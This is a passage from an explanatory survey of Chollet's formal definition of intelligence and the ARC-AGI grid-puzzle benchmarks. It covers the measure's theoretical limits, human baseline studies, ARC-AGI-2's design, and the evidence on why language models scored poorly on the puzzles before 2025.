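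Chollet leaves other kinds of efficiency out of the formula because he thinks information efficiency is the most useful target for AI research at present. He adds that it is often a proxy for energy and risk efficiency. A robot that learns to walk from ten falls probably uses less electricity and breaks fewer parts than one that needs ten thousand. Anyone who needs the other kinds could add them to the formula as extra penalties.

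Computation is the hardest of these to ignore. If two systems start with the same knowledge and see the same examples, one that tests a trillion candidate programs on each puzzle can get the same score as one that finds the rule in a few tries. Many people would call the second system more intelligent.

### No one can compute it

A more basic problem, which Legg and Hutter's measure shares, is that no program can calculate $H$ for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could search through all strings until it found one with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, but by definition no program that short can print the string.

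The length of any program that outputs a string is an upper limit on the string's complexity. But Yuri Gurevich notes in *On a measure of intelligence* that no computable method can even stay within a fixed distance of the true value. Upper limits also help very little with a fraction, because the true numerator and denominator may both be lower than their upper limits, so the true fraction could be higher or lower than the estimate.

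The choice of programming language matters here, as it did for Legg and Hutter. Chollet correctly says that changing the language changes $H$ by at most a constant, because a program in one language can run in another with a translator attached. That constant hardly matters for a very long string, but it can greatly change a ratio. Gurevich takes a task with a generalization difficulty of 1/100 and switches to a language that adds a million bits to every length. The difficulty becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is nearly 1.

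The parcel sorters show how this affects the final score. If every program in a language must begin with the same 1,000 useless bits, those bits cancel out of the denominator, because priors and experience are differences between two lengths, but they stay in the numerator. The fast learner now scores 1,040/100, or 10.4, and the slow one about 5.8. The fast learner that was given 90 bits scores 10.05. Without the extra 1,000 bits, its score was an eighth of the ordinary fast learner's, and now it is only about 3 per cent lower.

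Nobody would choose that language on purpose, and people could agree on a plain one with little built into it. Gurevich grants that this is possible in principle, but he doubts that the approach rests on the theory of algorithmic complexity. Chollet proves no theorems with the theory, and Gurevich thinks Chollet uses it as inspiration. That seems fair, since the arguments about priors and practice are just as strong without the notation.

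The evaluator also chooses the weights, the thresholds and the scope. Suppose one learner scores 0.4 on puzzles and 0.1 on navigation, and another scores 0.2 and 0.3. With equal weights they tie at 0.25, so giving either task more weight decides which learner counts as more intelligent. Chollet calls the weights a subjective frame of reference. He defines a system's own scope as the valued tasks it is able to learn, so averaging each system over its own scope would ignore the tasks a narrow system cannot learn. He advises comparing systems only over tasks that all of them can learn, at a fixed level of skill.

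### Attempts to measure something close to it

No one appears to have calculated Chollet's quantity for a real system. Several groups have measured substitutes, but each had to replace at least one of his terms with something easier to measure.

The closest attempt is the "g-index", which Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, tried out on GPT-2 and a similar model called GPT-Neo. The models had to turn English requests, such as searching the web and saving the results, into small programs drawn as networks of connected steps. The contribution of one task to the score is

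$$\sqrt{e^{12\theta}\sum_{i} W_{C_i}\,\frac{GD}{\rho + E}}$$

Here $\theta$ is how closely the generated program matches a reference program, and $W_{C_i}$ shrinks as the number of training examples in a domain grows. $GD$ depends on the distance between the reference program and the nearest one in the training set, which clearly follows Chollet. But $E$ is the logarithm of the computation used in training, which he deliberately left out, and $\rho$, which represents the priors, is a negligible constant.

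The smallest model, with 345 million parameters, got the highest score, 7,903. GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion, got 6,421 after about 70 times as much computation. These scores are weak evidence that the smallest model is more efficient. Every model had been pretrained before the experiment began, and Venkatasubramanian and colleagues say they don't know how to measure what pretraining contributed, so the experiment left out one of the two terms in Chollet's denominator. The test programs were also very close to the training programs, which left little generalization to measure.

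*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2023) estimates generalization difficulty alone. The measure is based on the probability that a function works on new data if it is picked at random from all the functions in an enormous collection that fit the training data perfectly. Each halving of that probability adds one bit of difficulty. The paper estimates about $10^{41}$ bits for ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs, and about $10^{145}$ bits for learning to distinguish 20 handwritten characters after seeing one example of each.

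Those figures are far larger than the size of any real model, and they come from a chain of approximations that Boopathy and colleagues do not present as precise. By their method, even a crude linear classifier provides more than four fifths as much information about ImageNet as the best model they list. The ranking of tasks is more interesting than the numbers. Their measure grows exponentially with the number of ways inputs can vary, so a task with simple drawings and very few examples can require more generalization than one with detailed photographs.

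*Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, a 2024 follow-up by Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, replaces the upper limits with a direct estimate from sampled functions. It also shows explicitly that the result depends on the starting collection, which is an arbitrary choice, like the choice of programming language. If the collection contains only networks designed for images, recognizing images takes less additional information than if it contains networks of every kind.

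*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) addresses both computability and language by changing the measure. It uses Leonid Levin's variant of algorithmic complexity, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so doubling the running time adds one bit. It also uses a language model as the computer. The programs are then descriptions in words, and a description counts as short if the model assigns it a high probability. "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" is short by this measure, although a program for a bare-bones computer would have to spell out the whole list.

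In his test, systems had to continue sequences, and their success fell as the estimated number of bits rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79 across twelve models. This is good evidence that program length can predict difficulty in practice, but the estimates depend on the reference model. One sequence takes 272 bits to describe on one model with 14 billion parameters and 234 on another of the same size.

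*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) measures improvement per dollar rather than program length. In its tests, frozen language models play chess, Go and Hex, write notes and small tools, and then use them in new games. GPT-5.6 Sol improved at a rate of 298 percentage points per $1,000 of learning cost and Claude Fable 5 at a rate of 57, although Fable reached the higher level of play. So the most skilled system was not the most efficient learner, which Chollet's distinction allows. But the rate depends on what companies charge, and it doesn't adjust for how much chess each model had learned in pretraining. In NetHack, a long dungeon game, GPT-5.6 Sol got slightly worse with practice.

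### Designing a test without the numbers

The definition can still guide test design, because a designer can hold a term roughly constant without measuring it. Chollet thinks it is impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully, and he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. The comparison then depends on how much experience each system needs to reach the same level of skill.

His guidelines for a benchmark follow the formula fairly closely. To control priors, the test should list all the knowledge it assumes and limit it to what humans have from birth. To control experience, it should give everyone the same small amount of data and avoid tasks for which developers can generate more data. To keep generalization difficulty high, the hidden tasks should be new to both the system and its developers. He also asks designers to check whether success on the test predicts success at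 real tasks, which no formula can establish.

If all this works, the percentage of tasks solved roughly measures learning efficiency, since every test-taker has had about the same help. But the scoring itself no longer corrects for anything. Hernández-Orallo objects that Chollet's formalism "plays no operative role" in the ARC tests, whose designers mostly made the puzzles by hand and judged their difficulty by how well people did on them. He is right that no ARC score includes a measured value for priors or generalization difficulty, though the third test does count actions, which partly substitutes for measuring experience.

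A percentage score therefore measures what Chollet intends only for systems that have no priors beyond those the test assumes. The 2019 paper states that AI systems with more extensive priors "should not be benchmarked using such a test". A language model trained on much of the internet starts with far more than an infant's knowledge of objects and numbers, but it is much harder to say how much of the extra knowledge helps with a grid of coloured cells.

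## How the grid-puzzle tests are built and how people score on them

In an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few example pairs of input and output grids, then draws the output for a test grid. Each grid is a rectangle of cells, from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours. The median grid in the 2019 set is 9 cells high and 10 wide. A puzzle has 3.3 example pairs on average and usually one test grid, occasionally two or three. The data files store each grid as a list of numbers from 0 to 9. The colours are only for people's convenience, and developers often give language models the numbers.

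ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a sample puzzle on 2 by 2 grids. In each example, the input has one coloured cell and three empty ones, and the output has all four cells filled with that colour. The examples use colours 1, 4 and 6, but the test grid uses colour 8, so a solver that had learned a separate rule for each of the three example colours would fail the test.

The solver has to choose the answer's height and width and the colour of every cell. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong, and a puzzle with two test grids counts as solved only if both answers are right. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test grid, in case a puzzle was slightly ambiguous or someone made a mistake filling in the cells. ARC Prize allows two attempts.

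### One puzzle from first look to answer

*Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021) describes a public training puzzle it calls the box alignment task. The puzzle has three example pairs, and each input contains a red, a blue and a yellow box at different heights.

The output contains the same three boxes, with the same shapes and colours, but now they are level with one another. So the rule probably doesn't involve counting, recolouring or resizing. It isn't yet clear from this single pair what decides the level. The boxes might always go to a particular row, or to the average of their three heights.

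Comparing each input with its output shows that the blue box never moves, while the red and yellow boxes slide straight up or down until they are level with it. To answer, the solver can copy the test grid and slide the red and yellow boxes level with the blue one.

Most people in the study began by setting the size of the answer grid or copying the test grid into it, then worked on one box at a time. In their most common wrong answers, the boxes were level and had the right shapes and colours, so the mistake was mostly in their horizontal position. The program that won the 2020 contest made stranger errors on this puzzle. It stretched some boxes far out of shape, and one seemed to wrap around the edge of the grid.

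### Core knowledge

A person sees a patch of red cells as one object that remains the same object when it moves. This is an example of core knowledge, a concept associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Chollet groups the knowledge that the puzzles assume into four categories.

| System | What the solver needs | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | To see cells that touch or share a colour as one thing, which persists behind noise or other objects and can affect things it touches | Move the red shape until it touches the blue one |
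| Agents | To see a change as an action with a goal | Extend a line that turns at obstacles and reaches its target efficiently |
| Number | To count, compare, sort, add and subtract, with amounts below about ten | Find the shape that appears most often |
| Geometry | To recognize lines, symmetry, rotation, changes of size, and inside and outside | Complete a symmetrical pattern |

Chollet admits that the puzzles may not strictly require a concept of agents, because a still grid doesn't show time passing, but people find it natural to read the input and output as the start and end of a purposeful process.

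The puzzles leave out language, pictures of real objects, and everyday facts to keep the comparison between solvers fair. A solver should never need to know what a digit or a road sign means.

Adults probably don't use only core knowledge, though. In written explanations of their answers, people in Johnson and colleagues' study used words such as "tetris", "vessel" and "flower". They also did worse on puzzles that took more words to explain (the correlation was −0.50). Johnson and colleagues suggest that existing concepts, and perhaps language itself, help people come up with possible rules. An infant's knowledge may be enough in principle to solve the puzzles, but nobody has tested this with infants. One weakness Chollet listed is that nobody knows exactly what knowledge is innate, or whether ARC captures it correctly.

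### Training, evaluation and hidden puzzles

The format resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test from the 1930s in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Chollet made most of the puzzles by hand because a program that generated them would presumably be quite simple, and a developer who worked out how it operated could solve every puzzle it produced.

In 2019, Chollet published 400 puzzles for training and 400 for evaluation, and kept another 200 hidden. Developers can use the training puzzles to check their programs and teach them core knowledge, but memorizing the answers doesn't help because the evaluation puzzles are all different from the training ones. The contests from 2020 to 2024 used 100 of the hidden puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*, the other 100 became the semi-private set for commercial models in mid-2024.

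### How people score on ARC-AGI-1

Chollet's evidence in 2019 that people could solve the puzzles was that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each one. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people also tried the private set and scored 97 and 98 per cent. Those are the best individual scores on a complete set in these studies, but they don't show how ordinary people would do.

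Johnson and colleagues recruited 95 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each person tried 10 of 40 puzzles selected from the training set, with three attempts at each. The average success rate was 83.8 per cent, and a puzzle took about three minutes. Every puzzle was solved by at least one person, though the success rate on the hardest was only 38.1 per cent.

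These 40 puzzles were probably easier than most. The researchers excluded any with an answer larger than 15 by 15, and the program that won the 2020 contest solved 57.5 per cent of them but about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. Its developer could study the training puzzles beforehand, which would also widen the difference.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) is the larger study, from the same group at New York University. It covers all 800 public puzzles and 1,729 people, again recruited through Mechanical Turk. Most people tried five puzzles, so an average of ten to twelve people tried each puzzle.

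| Attempts allowed | Average, training puzzles | Average, evaluation puzzles | Solved by anyone, training | Solved by anyone, evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

In the last two columns, a puzzle counts as solved if at least one of about ten participants got it right, and that can be a different participant for each puzzle. The 98.8 per cent for ARC-AGI-1 is therefore not any one person's score. It does show that nearly all the puzzles are solvable, and LeGris and colleagues rightly point out that having more people try each puzzle could only raise the figure.

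Individual scores varied widely. About a third of the people given evaluation puzzles solved every one they tried, and about a sixth solved none. Roughly a quarter of everyone given evaluation puzzles dropped out before finishing, so the three-attempt average on those puzzles could be anywhere from 55.9 per cent, if all the missing answers would have been wrong, to 68.9 per cent, if all would have been right.

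Motivation probably matters too. People received $10 for taking part and at most $1 more for getting a puzzle right. About a tenth of the wrong answers were copies of a grid already on the screen, which may mean some people had given up. LeGris and colleagues therefore describe the average score as specific to internet workers paid at a particular rate, and think that what people can solve at all is a more durable measure.

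Machines get two attempts, so the fairest human average to compare with their scores is the two-attempt figure, 60.2 per cent. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the second test, it listed 64.2 per cent for the average person beside the machines' two-attempt scores, which slightly overstates how well people do by comparison.

### What was wrong with the first test

Chollet listed several weaknesses of ARC in 2019. He had not measured how much generalization any puzzle required, and he had no evidence that success on ARC predicted success at anything else. He also thought marking a puzzle right or wrong was too crude. He would have preferred to let the solver request new inputs and submit answers until it could reliably get them right, and to score it by how much feedback it needed. That would have been much closer to his formal definition of intelligence.

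He also worried that 1,000 puzzles might overlap enough for a program to find an unintelligent shortcut. He planned public contests partly to expose any such shortcut, and they quickly did, as he expected. In the 2020 contest the best entry solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles, but a later analysis found that 49 per cent of them had been solved by at least one entry. The successful entries mostly used brute-force program search, which tries huge numbers of combinations of simple grid operations until one fits the examples.

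The pooled figure overstates what any one program could do, for the same reason that H-ARC's 98.8 per cent overstates what one person can do. Still, it is strong evidence that a method few people would call intelligent could solve nearly half of the hidden puzzles. Vahdati and colleagues trace the problem to puzzle rules that mostly take only one or two steps. With 100 basic operations, there are 10,000 two-step combinations, which a computer can easily check, but 10 billion five-step ones.

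A second problem was that the organizers kept reusing the hidden set. Four rounds of contests between 2020 and 2024 relied on the same 100 puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them. Entrants could learn about the puzzles from these scores without seeing the puzzles themselves. Suppose a team adds a routine for mirror images and its score rises by two points. The team can infer that about two of the 100 puzzles probably involve mirror images, and it can keep tuning its program this way for months. A rising score could then partly reflect adaptation to those 100 puzzles.

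Chollet and colleagues also complain that the first test was too easy for able people, who could solve over 97 per cent of its tasks without much effort. The test therefore couldn't distinguish a system at that level from a better one.

### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

Chollet and colleagues started work on a replacement for the first test in late 2021 and released it in March 2025. It keeps the same format of coloured grids and example pairs. ARC Prize removed from the evaluation sets every puzzle that an entry in the 2020 contest had solved, and reviewers looked for pairs of puzzles that a single program could solve. The new puzzles generally have larger grids, more objects and more ideas, and their rules combine in ways that were rare in the first test.

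Some puzzles have several rules at once. In one public example, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes outside the holes, and fit each shape into the hole that matches it. In another, the solver has to place objects one at a time, in order, because the position of each depends on where the last one went.

Other rules depend on context. One puzzle requires the solver to stack shapes at the side of the grid, and the colour of a shape's outline determines whether it goes left or right. A program that finds the stacking rule but not the role of the outline colour will fail.

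The designers also introduced symbols. Because the test excludes learned symbols, the puzzle itself supplies their meaning. In one public example, coloured rectangles with holes in them serve as a key. A rectangle with two holes would show which colour to give the shapes that have two holes. ARC Prize singled out such symbols as a particular difficulty for reasoning models, which at first scored in the low single digits on ARC-AGI-2.

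There are 1,000 public training puzzles and three evaluation sets (public, semi-private and private) with 120 puzzles each. Chollet and colleagues divided the evaluation puzzles so that average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between the sets. So if a model does much better on the public set than on a hidden one, it is unlikely to be because the public puzzles are easier for people.

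To find out how hard the candidate puzzles were, the foundation tested them on 407 people in person in San Diego. Participants worked alone at computers for 90 minutes and received $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, including grids from puzzles that the designers later rejected, and 62 per cent of the attempts were correct. Occupation, mathematical background and programming experience had no clear relationship with performance.

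How much longer ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take than ARC-AGI-1 puzzles is less certain. *ARC-AGI-3* gives averages of about 5 minutes and 30 seconds, respectively. But the San Diego testers averaged 2.7 minutes per completed ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, while people in the H-ARC study spent over four minutes per attempt on ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles. The two studies used different software and paid people differently, so their times aren't really comparable, but they give little support for a tenfold difference.

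### What "100 per cent" means

ARC Prize lists human performance on ARC-AGI-2 as 100 per cent, meaning that at least two people solved each evaluation puzzle within two attempts. The figure is not an average or any one person's score. Participants tried about 33 test grids each, so the study can't show what the best person would score on a whole evaluation set.

The human score of 100 per cent also results from how the designers chose the puzzles. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) states that they discarded any candidate that fewer than two people solved. This guaranteed the score, however hard the remaining puzzles were for most people.

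*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the 100 per cent figure makes the second test look easier for people than the first, for which ARC Prize lists 98 per cent. The critique treats the 98 as one person's score on the private set. It may be another pooled figure, because ARC Prize says it comes from the public puzzles, and people in the H-ARC study together solved 97.8 per cent of those in two attempts. Either way, comparing 98 with 100 doesn't show which test is harder.

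Another objection in the critique is that a puzzle with several test grids could pass the first screening if people solved only one grid. This is a fair reading of the rule, but Chollet and colleagues add that two independent testers later completed every puzzle in the three evaluation sets.

The average person scores far below 100 per cent, though the exact figure is uncertain. ARC Prize lists 60 per cent. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 66 per cent of the test grids they attempted, or 75 per cent if each puzzle counts equally, but the critique argues that easier training puzzles raise the second figure. It estimates from a chart in their paper that 4.8 out of nine or ten people solved a typical semi-private puzzle, an average of at most 53 per cent. This rough estimate is probably the most relevant one for comparison with a model's semi-private score.

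A threshold of two solvers also lets some very hard puzzles through by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least two of nine testers solve it is about 26 per cent. On the other hand, the pay scheme may have lowered the averages. People had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so anyone trying to earn the most would have skipped difficult puzzles for easier ones.

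## Why language models scored poorly from 2020 to 2024

From about 2020 to 2024, language models asked directly for the answer solved very few ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. By early 2026, Vahdati and colleagues list a model scoring above 96 per cent. The reason for the earlier low scores matters because one explanation implied that making models larger would hardly help, while the other left that open.

In the simplest test, a researcher writes the puzzle as text and asks the model for the output grid. In *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024) told models that every pair of grids followed the same transformation, wrote out the example pairs as rows of digits, and had the models continue the text after the test input. The models were not trained on the puzzle and could not check their answers. The table combines their first-attempt results for LLaMA, GPT-3.5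 and GPT-4 with scores for the other models from *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024).

| Model | Parameters | Public evaluation set (400 puzzles) | Semi-private set (100 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0% | – |
| LLaMA-65B (2023) | 65 billion | 1.3% | – |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | undisclosed | 1% | – |
| GPT-4 (2023) | undisclosed | 3.8% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 (2024) | undisclosed | 8% | 4.5% |
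| GPT-4o (2024) | undisclosed | 9% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | undisclosed | 21% | 14% |

Contamination may have raised the public scores, because those puzzles are on GitHub, a site for sharing code that companies use for training data.

OpenAI's models rose from 0 per cent with GPT-3 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Its summary of the period leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got 14 per cent on the same hidden puzzles with the same prompt as GPT-4o. Even 14 per cent was poor, given that a brute-force search program had solved about a fifth of the private set in 2020.

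Chollet and colleagues write that developers scaled up base language models by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024. They don't specify what grew by that much, but they probably mean training computation. They can't mean parameters, because 10,000 times GPT-3's 175 billion would be 1.75 quadrillion.

Exam scores rose as the models grew. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 got about 44 per cent and GPT-4 about 86 per cent. By mid-2024 the leading models were getting about 95 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. In one of them, a fifth of a class of 30 are aged 12, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11, and the model has to work out how many are some other age. (The answer is 11.) Yet a model that could pass most of MMLU could still fail 96 per cent of a set of coloured-grid puzzles.

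### Chollet's store of programs

Chollet gave his explanation in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, and again that December in the ARC Prize post. He thinks of a language model as a store of "vector programs", small functions held in the parameters that each turn one kind of text into another. Pretraining fills the store with millions of them. When given a prompt, the model retrieves the function that fits the prompt best and runs it on the input. Chollet calls this "memorize, fetch, apply".

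He also calls the model an "interpolative memory". Training fits a complicated curve to the data, so the model can give sensible answers for cases between the ones it trained on, in effect by blending stored programs. In his view, it can't assemble stored pieces into a new program for a problem outside the data. An ARC puzzle requires this, even though the program is usually short and uses only simple pieces that the model already has.

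Chollet said the arithmetic problem about the class is different because a model can recognize the type of problem, put in the new numbers and run a familiar procedure. His other example is the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. He said models could manage shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed with nine. A shift of nine is no harder for someone who knows the general method.

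If he is right, larger models should keep improving on exams, where new questions resemble old ones, and improve very little on puzzles with unfamiliar rules. A model should still fail a tiny, simple puzzle if the rule is strange enough. How a researcher writes the puzzle down shouldn't matter much, because the rule is equally new in any format.

It is less clear what evidence would count against Chollet's view. He told Patel that he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. Patel offered the example of Gemini 1.5, which could translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers after Google gave it a grammar book and dictionary. Chollet replied that Gemini had presumably found a suitable template in its vast training data. That may be true, but nobody can list the templates in a model, so he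 could give the same reply to almost any success. He also granted that language models generalize to some degree and that they differ from people partly in degree, but he did not say how large the difference is.

Chollet and colleagues had firmer evidence in the success of systems that adjusted a model's parameters to each puzzle. No model with fixed parameters that directly predicted the output grid, they wrote, had scored above 11 per cent. (Their own leaderboard has Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14, so they may have meant competition entries only.)

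### Could the models read the grids?

The main rival explanation is that the models often misread the grid and so failed before they could work out the rule. They received each grid as text, which is a single sequence. If a grid is 20 cells wide, the cell directly below another comes at least 20 positions later in the text. A horizontal bar becomes a run of identical digits, which is easy to pick out, but the digits of a vertical bar are separated by many others. People don't have this problem because they see the grid as a picture.

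When Patel raised this, Chollet answered that the grids are small, have only ten symbols and are easy to write as sequences. He added that a language model trained further on some of the puzzles can solve small variations of them, so it evidently can read the grids. But the further training may have taught it to read them.

In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 50 easy puzzles, all of which a search program with only 15 functions had solved. GPT-4 solved between 5 and 13 of them, depending on how the researchers wrote the grids and whether the prompt included worked examples. When they used part of the search program to find the objects in each grid, and gave GPT-4 a list of those objects and their properties instead of the rows of cells, it solved 23.

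They also made simple puzzles in two versions, one with the objects laid out horizontally and the other rotated a quarter turn so that they lay vertically. The table shows how many GPT-4 solved out of 50.

| Type of puzzle | Rows of cells, horizontal | Rows of cells, vertical | Object list, horizontal | Object list, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
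| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

This is very strong evidence that reading the grids was a problem. Turning a grid on its side left its rule just as familiar, but reduced GPT-4's correct answers from 46 to 1. The object list removed almost all of the difference.

Another of their tests resembles the Caesar cipher. In puzzles with only one row, GPT-4 solved 33 out of 50 when a block had to move one cell and 12 out of 50 when it had to move three. This gap looks like Chollet's pattern, in which models succeed on common cases and fail on less common ones, but it nearly disappeared with object lists, where the scores were 50 and 49.

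The object lists did give GPT-4 extra help, though. The researchers divided each grid in the way the search program had rated best for finding the solution, and working out what counts as an object is often a large part of solving a puzzle. A list of coordinates also turns "move three cells" into adding three, which is a very familiar program. On the full set of 400 training puzzles, the lists raised the number solved only from 81 to 97. If the 50 easy puzzles are among those 400, as they seem to be, the other 350 contributed only about six of the extra solutions.

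In a simpler approach, Bober-Irizar and Banerjee gave each model three guesses and used rotated and transposed versions of each puzzle, so that columns became rows. GPT-4 solved 32 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, up from 15. Some of that improvement must come from having three guesses instead of one.

### Larger grids and pictures

In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (December 2024), Bober-Irizar, who blogs as anokas, sorted the puzzles by the total number of cells in their example grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles but badly on those with more than about 512 cells, and most puzzles have around 1,000. People's success rates in the H-ARC study did not depend on size in this way, so the larger puzzles don't seem to have harder rules, at least for people.

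He then took 39 puzzles that o1-mini, a small early reasoning model, had solved, and doubled every row and column. A person would hardly notice the difference, but the model solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. Some of the drop is due to chance, because o1-mini doesn't always solve the same puzzle twice. On an ordinary retest, it had solved 39 of 57 puzzles that it had solved before. That variation is much too small to explain a fall from 39 to 8.

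Language models may have scored poorly partly because they made errors when writing out the answer, and a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a model has inferred the correct rule and gets each cell right with probability 0.999, independently of the others. It will complete a 90-cell grid correctly about 91 per cent of the time, but a 900-cell grid only about 41 per cent of the time. anokas found cases in which even o3 clearly had the right approach but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size.

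Xu and colleagues attached images of their 50 easy puzzles to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and it solved 2. Images might have been expected to help if the obstacle was text. The result is only weak evidence against the simplest form of the reading explanation, however, because GPT-4V may have been even worse at reading grids from images. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) suggest a possible reason. Image models cut a picture into patches of fixed size, and the edges of the patches may not line up with the edges of the cells.

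### Patterns in random symbols

The models had some ability to handle abstract patterns. In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023), Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 solved 85 of the 800 public ARC puzzles with no extra training. Several systems built specially for ARC solved fewer, though one brute-force search program solved 130.

The way models split up text also explained some of the scores near zero. A language model receives text in chunks called tokens, and some models turn "8686" into two chunks of "86", which hides any rule that swaps single digits. Putting spaces between the digits fixes this. The problem probably didn't lower GPT-3's score much, however, because text-davinci-001, an early model in the GPT-3 family, solved only 11 of the 800 puzzles even with the digits separated.

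In one test, Mirchandani and colleagues replaced the ten digits with randomly chosen tokens, so that every 8 might become the word "falls". Text-davinci-003 still solved 44 puzzles on average. It can't have been reproducing answers from online text, since nobody had written the puzzles that way. They also used a program to generate new sequence puzzles from operations such as reversing, swapping and repeating, sometimes several at once. The model got 75 per cent of these right, and 58 per cent with random symbols.

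Chollet's account can explain part of this. A stored program for reversing a list should work on any symbols, and he would expect a loss like the fall from 85 to 44 when the material becomes unfamiliar. The generated puzzles are harder for his account to explain. If a model can apply several operations in a newly generated combination, it is doing at least a little assembly.

### Which explanation fitted better

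Evidence up to the end of 2024 favoured the view that models failed individual tasks because they had trouble reading the grids. Rotating or enlarging a grid doesn't change the rule, and nothing in Chollet's account suggests that either should matter so much. A good part of the low score therefore reflected how well models handled long strings of digits. anokas repeats a comparison between giving a language model flat text and asking people to reason in four dimensions, but asks whether the defect is in the test or in the model. A generally intelligent system should arguably be able to cope with an awkward format.

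Trouble reading the puzzles can't explain all the failures. Even when GPT-4 was given lists of the objects in each puzzle, it failed 27 of the 50 easy puzzles and 303 of the 400 training puzzles. The object lists may have been wrong for some of those, but probably not for most. The models also seem to have been bad at working out new rules. Chollet's account describes that weakness fairly, except that he tended to say "never" where "rarely" would be more accurate. GPT-4o's scores support the milder word. It got 5 per cent when simply asked for answers, and 43 per cent when Ryan Greenblatt had it write thousands of programs per puzzle and kept the ones that fitted the examples.

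The low scores were weaker evidence against scaling than many people thought. Meta trained its LLaMA models in similar ways, and the number of the 400 public evaluation puzzles they solved within three guesses rose from 1 to 13 as their size increased from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Chollet could say that a larger model stores more and so happens to cover a few more puzzles, while an advocate of scaling could say that the ability was just beginning to appear. The gain is too small to show which explanation is right. Still, in early 2024 these numbers gave little reason to expect that size alone would soon bring the models up to human level.

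### The prize and the debate

Chollet and Knoop announced the ARC Prize on 11 June 2024, and Patel released his interview with them the same day. The grand prize was for the first team to reach 85 per cent on the private set and publish its solution. Knoop gave the sum as $500,000, but the later report gives $600,000. Entries ran offline on a single, rather old graphics processor, with 12 hours for 100 puzzles, or about seven minutes each. Knoop described 85 per cent as the lower bound of the human average, and Chollet said that average people had scored about 85. The later H-ARC average of 64 per cent suggests that they overestimated the human average and that the target was well above it.

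In October the ARC Prize home page read "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed." Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years, because it had led the big labs to stop publishing their research and drawn nearly everyone into language models.

Patel objected that the competition couldn't test scaling, because the leading models were about a thousand times larger than the competition's top model at the time, which had 240 million parameters. Chollet agreed that it would be very interesting to see what the largest models could do. On 27 June, ARC Prize introduced a second leaderboard, where entrants could use commercial models and spend up to $10,000.

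Patel argued for scaling, partly as devil's advocate. He pointed out that scores on other benchmarks had risen slowly and then quickly, and asked why ARC would differ. He suggested that models trained on images from the start might do much better within a year. He also said researchers he knew expected to add deliberate reasoning to language models within a couple of years, by rewarding chains of reasoning that ended in a correct answer. They thought this would be relatively straightforward.

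Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80 per cent on ARC within a year, and he expected the eventual winner to combine deep learning with program search. He said that if a model whose developers had not tried to anticipate the test did reach 80 per cent, AI would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI. He also predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years. Knoop expected it to take years for anyone to win the prize.

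Knoop was right about 2024, as nobody won the grand prize that year. The researchers Patel had quoted were more accurate than Chollet about reasoning, because OpenAI's o3 scored above 80 per cent that December. Chollet then revised his view of what such models could do. But o3 had trained on most of the public training puzzles, so it didn't clearly meet the condition Chollet had set in June. It also received its grids as text, so the advance didn't depend on the image-trained models Patel had suggested.

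## Methods that adapt to each puzzle

A solver can test a rule before answering an ARC puzzle, because a correct rule must turn every example input into its output. A language model that directly generates the answer grid does not systematically use this test. The methods that first raised scores either run candidate programs on the examples or train a neural network on them.

Much of this work took place in the offline contests, which ran on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions.

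### Search over hand-written operations

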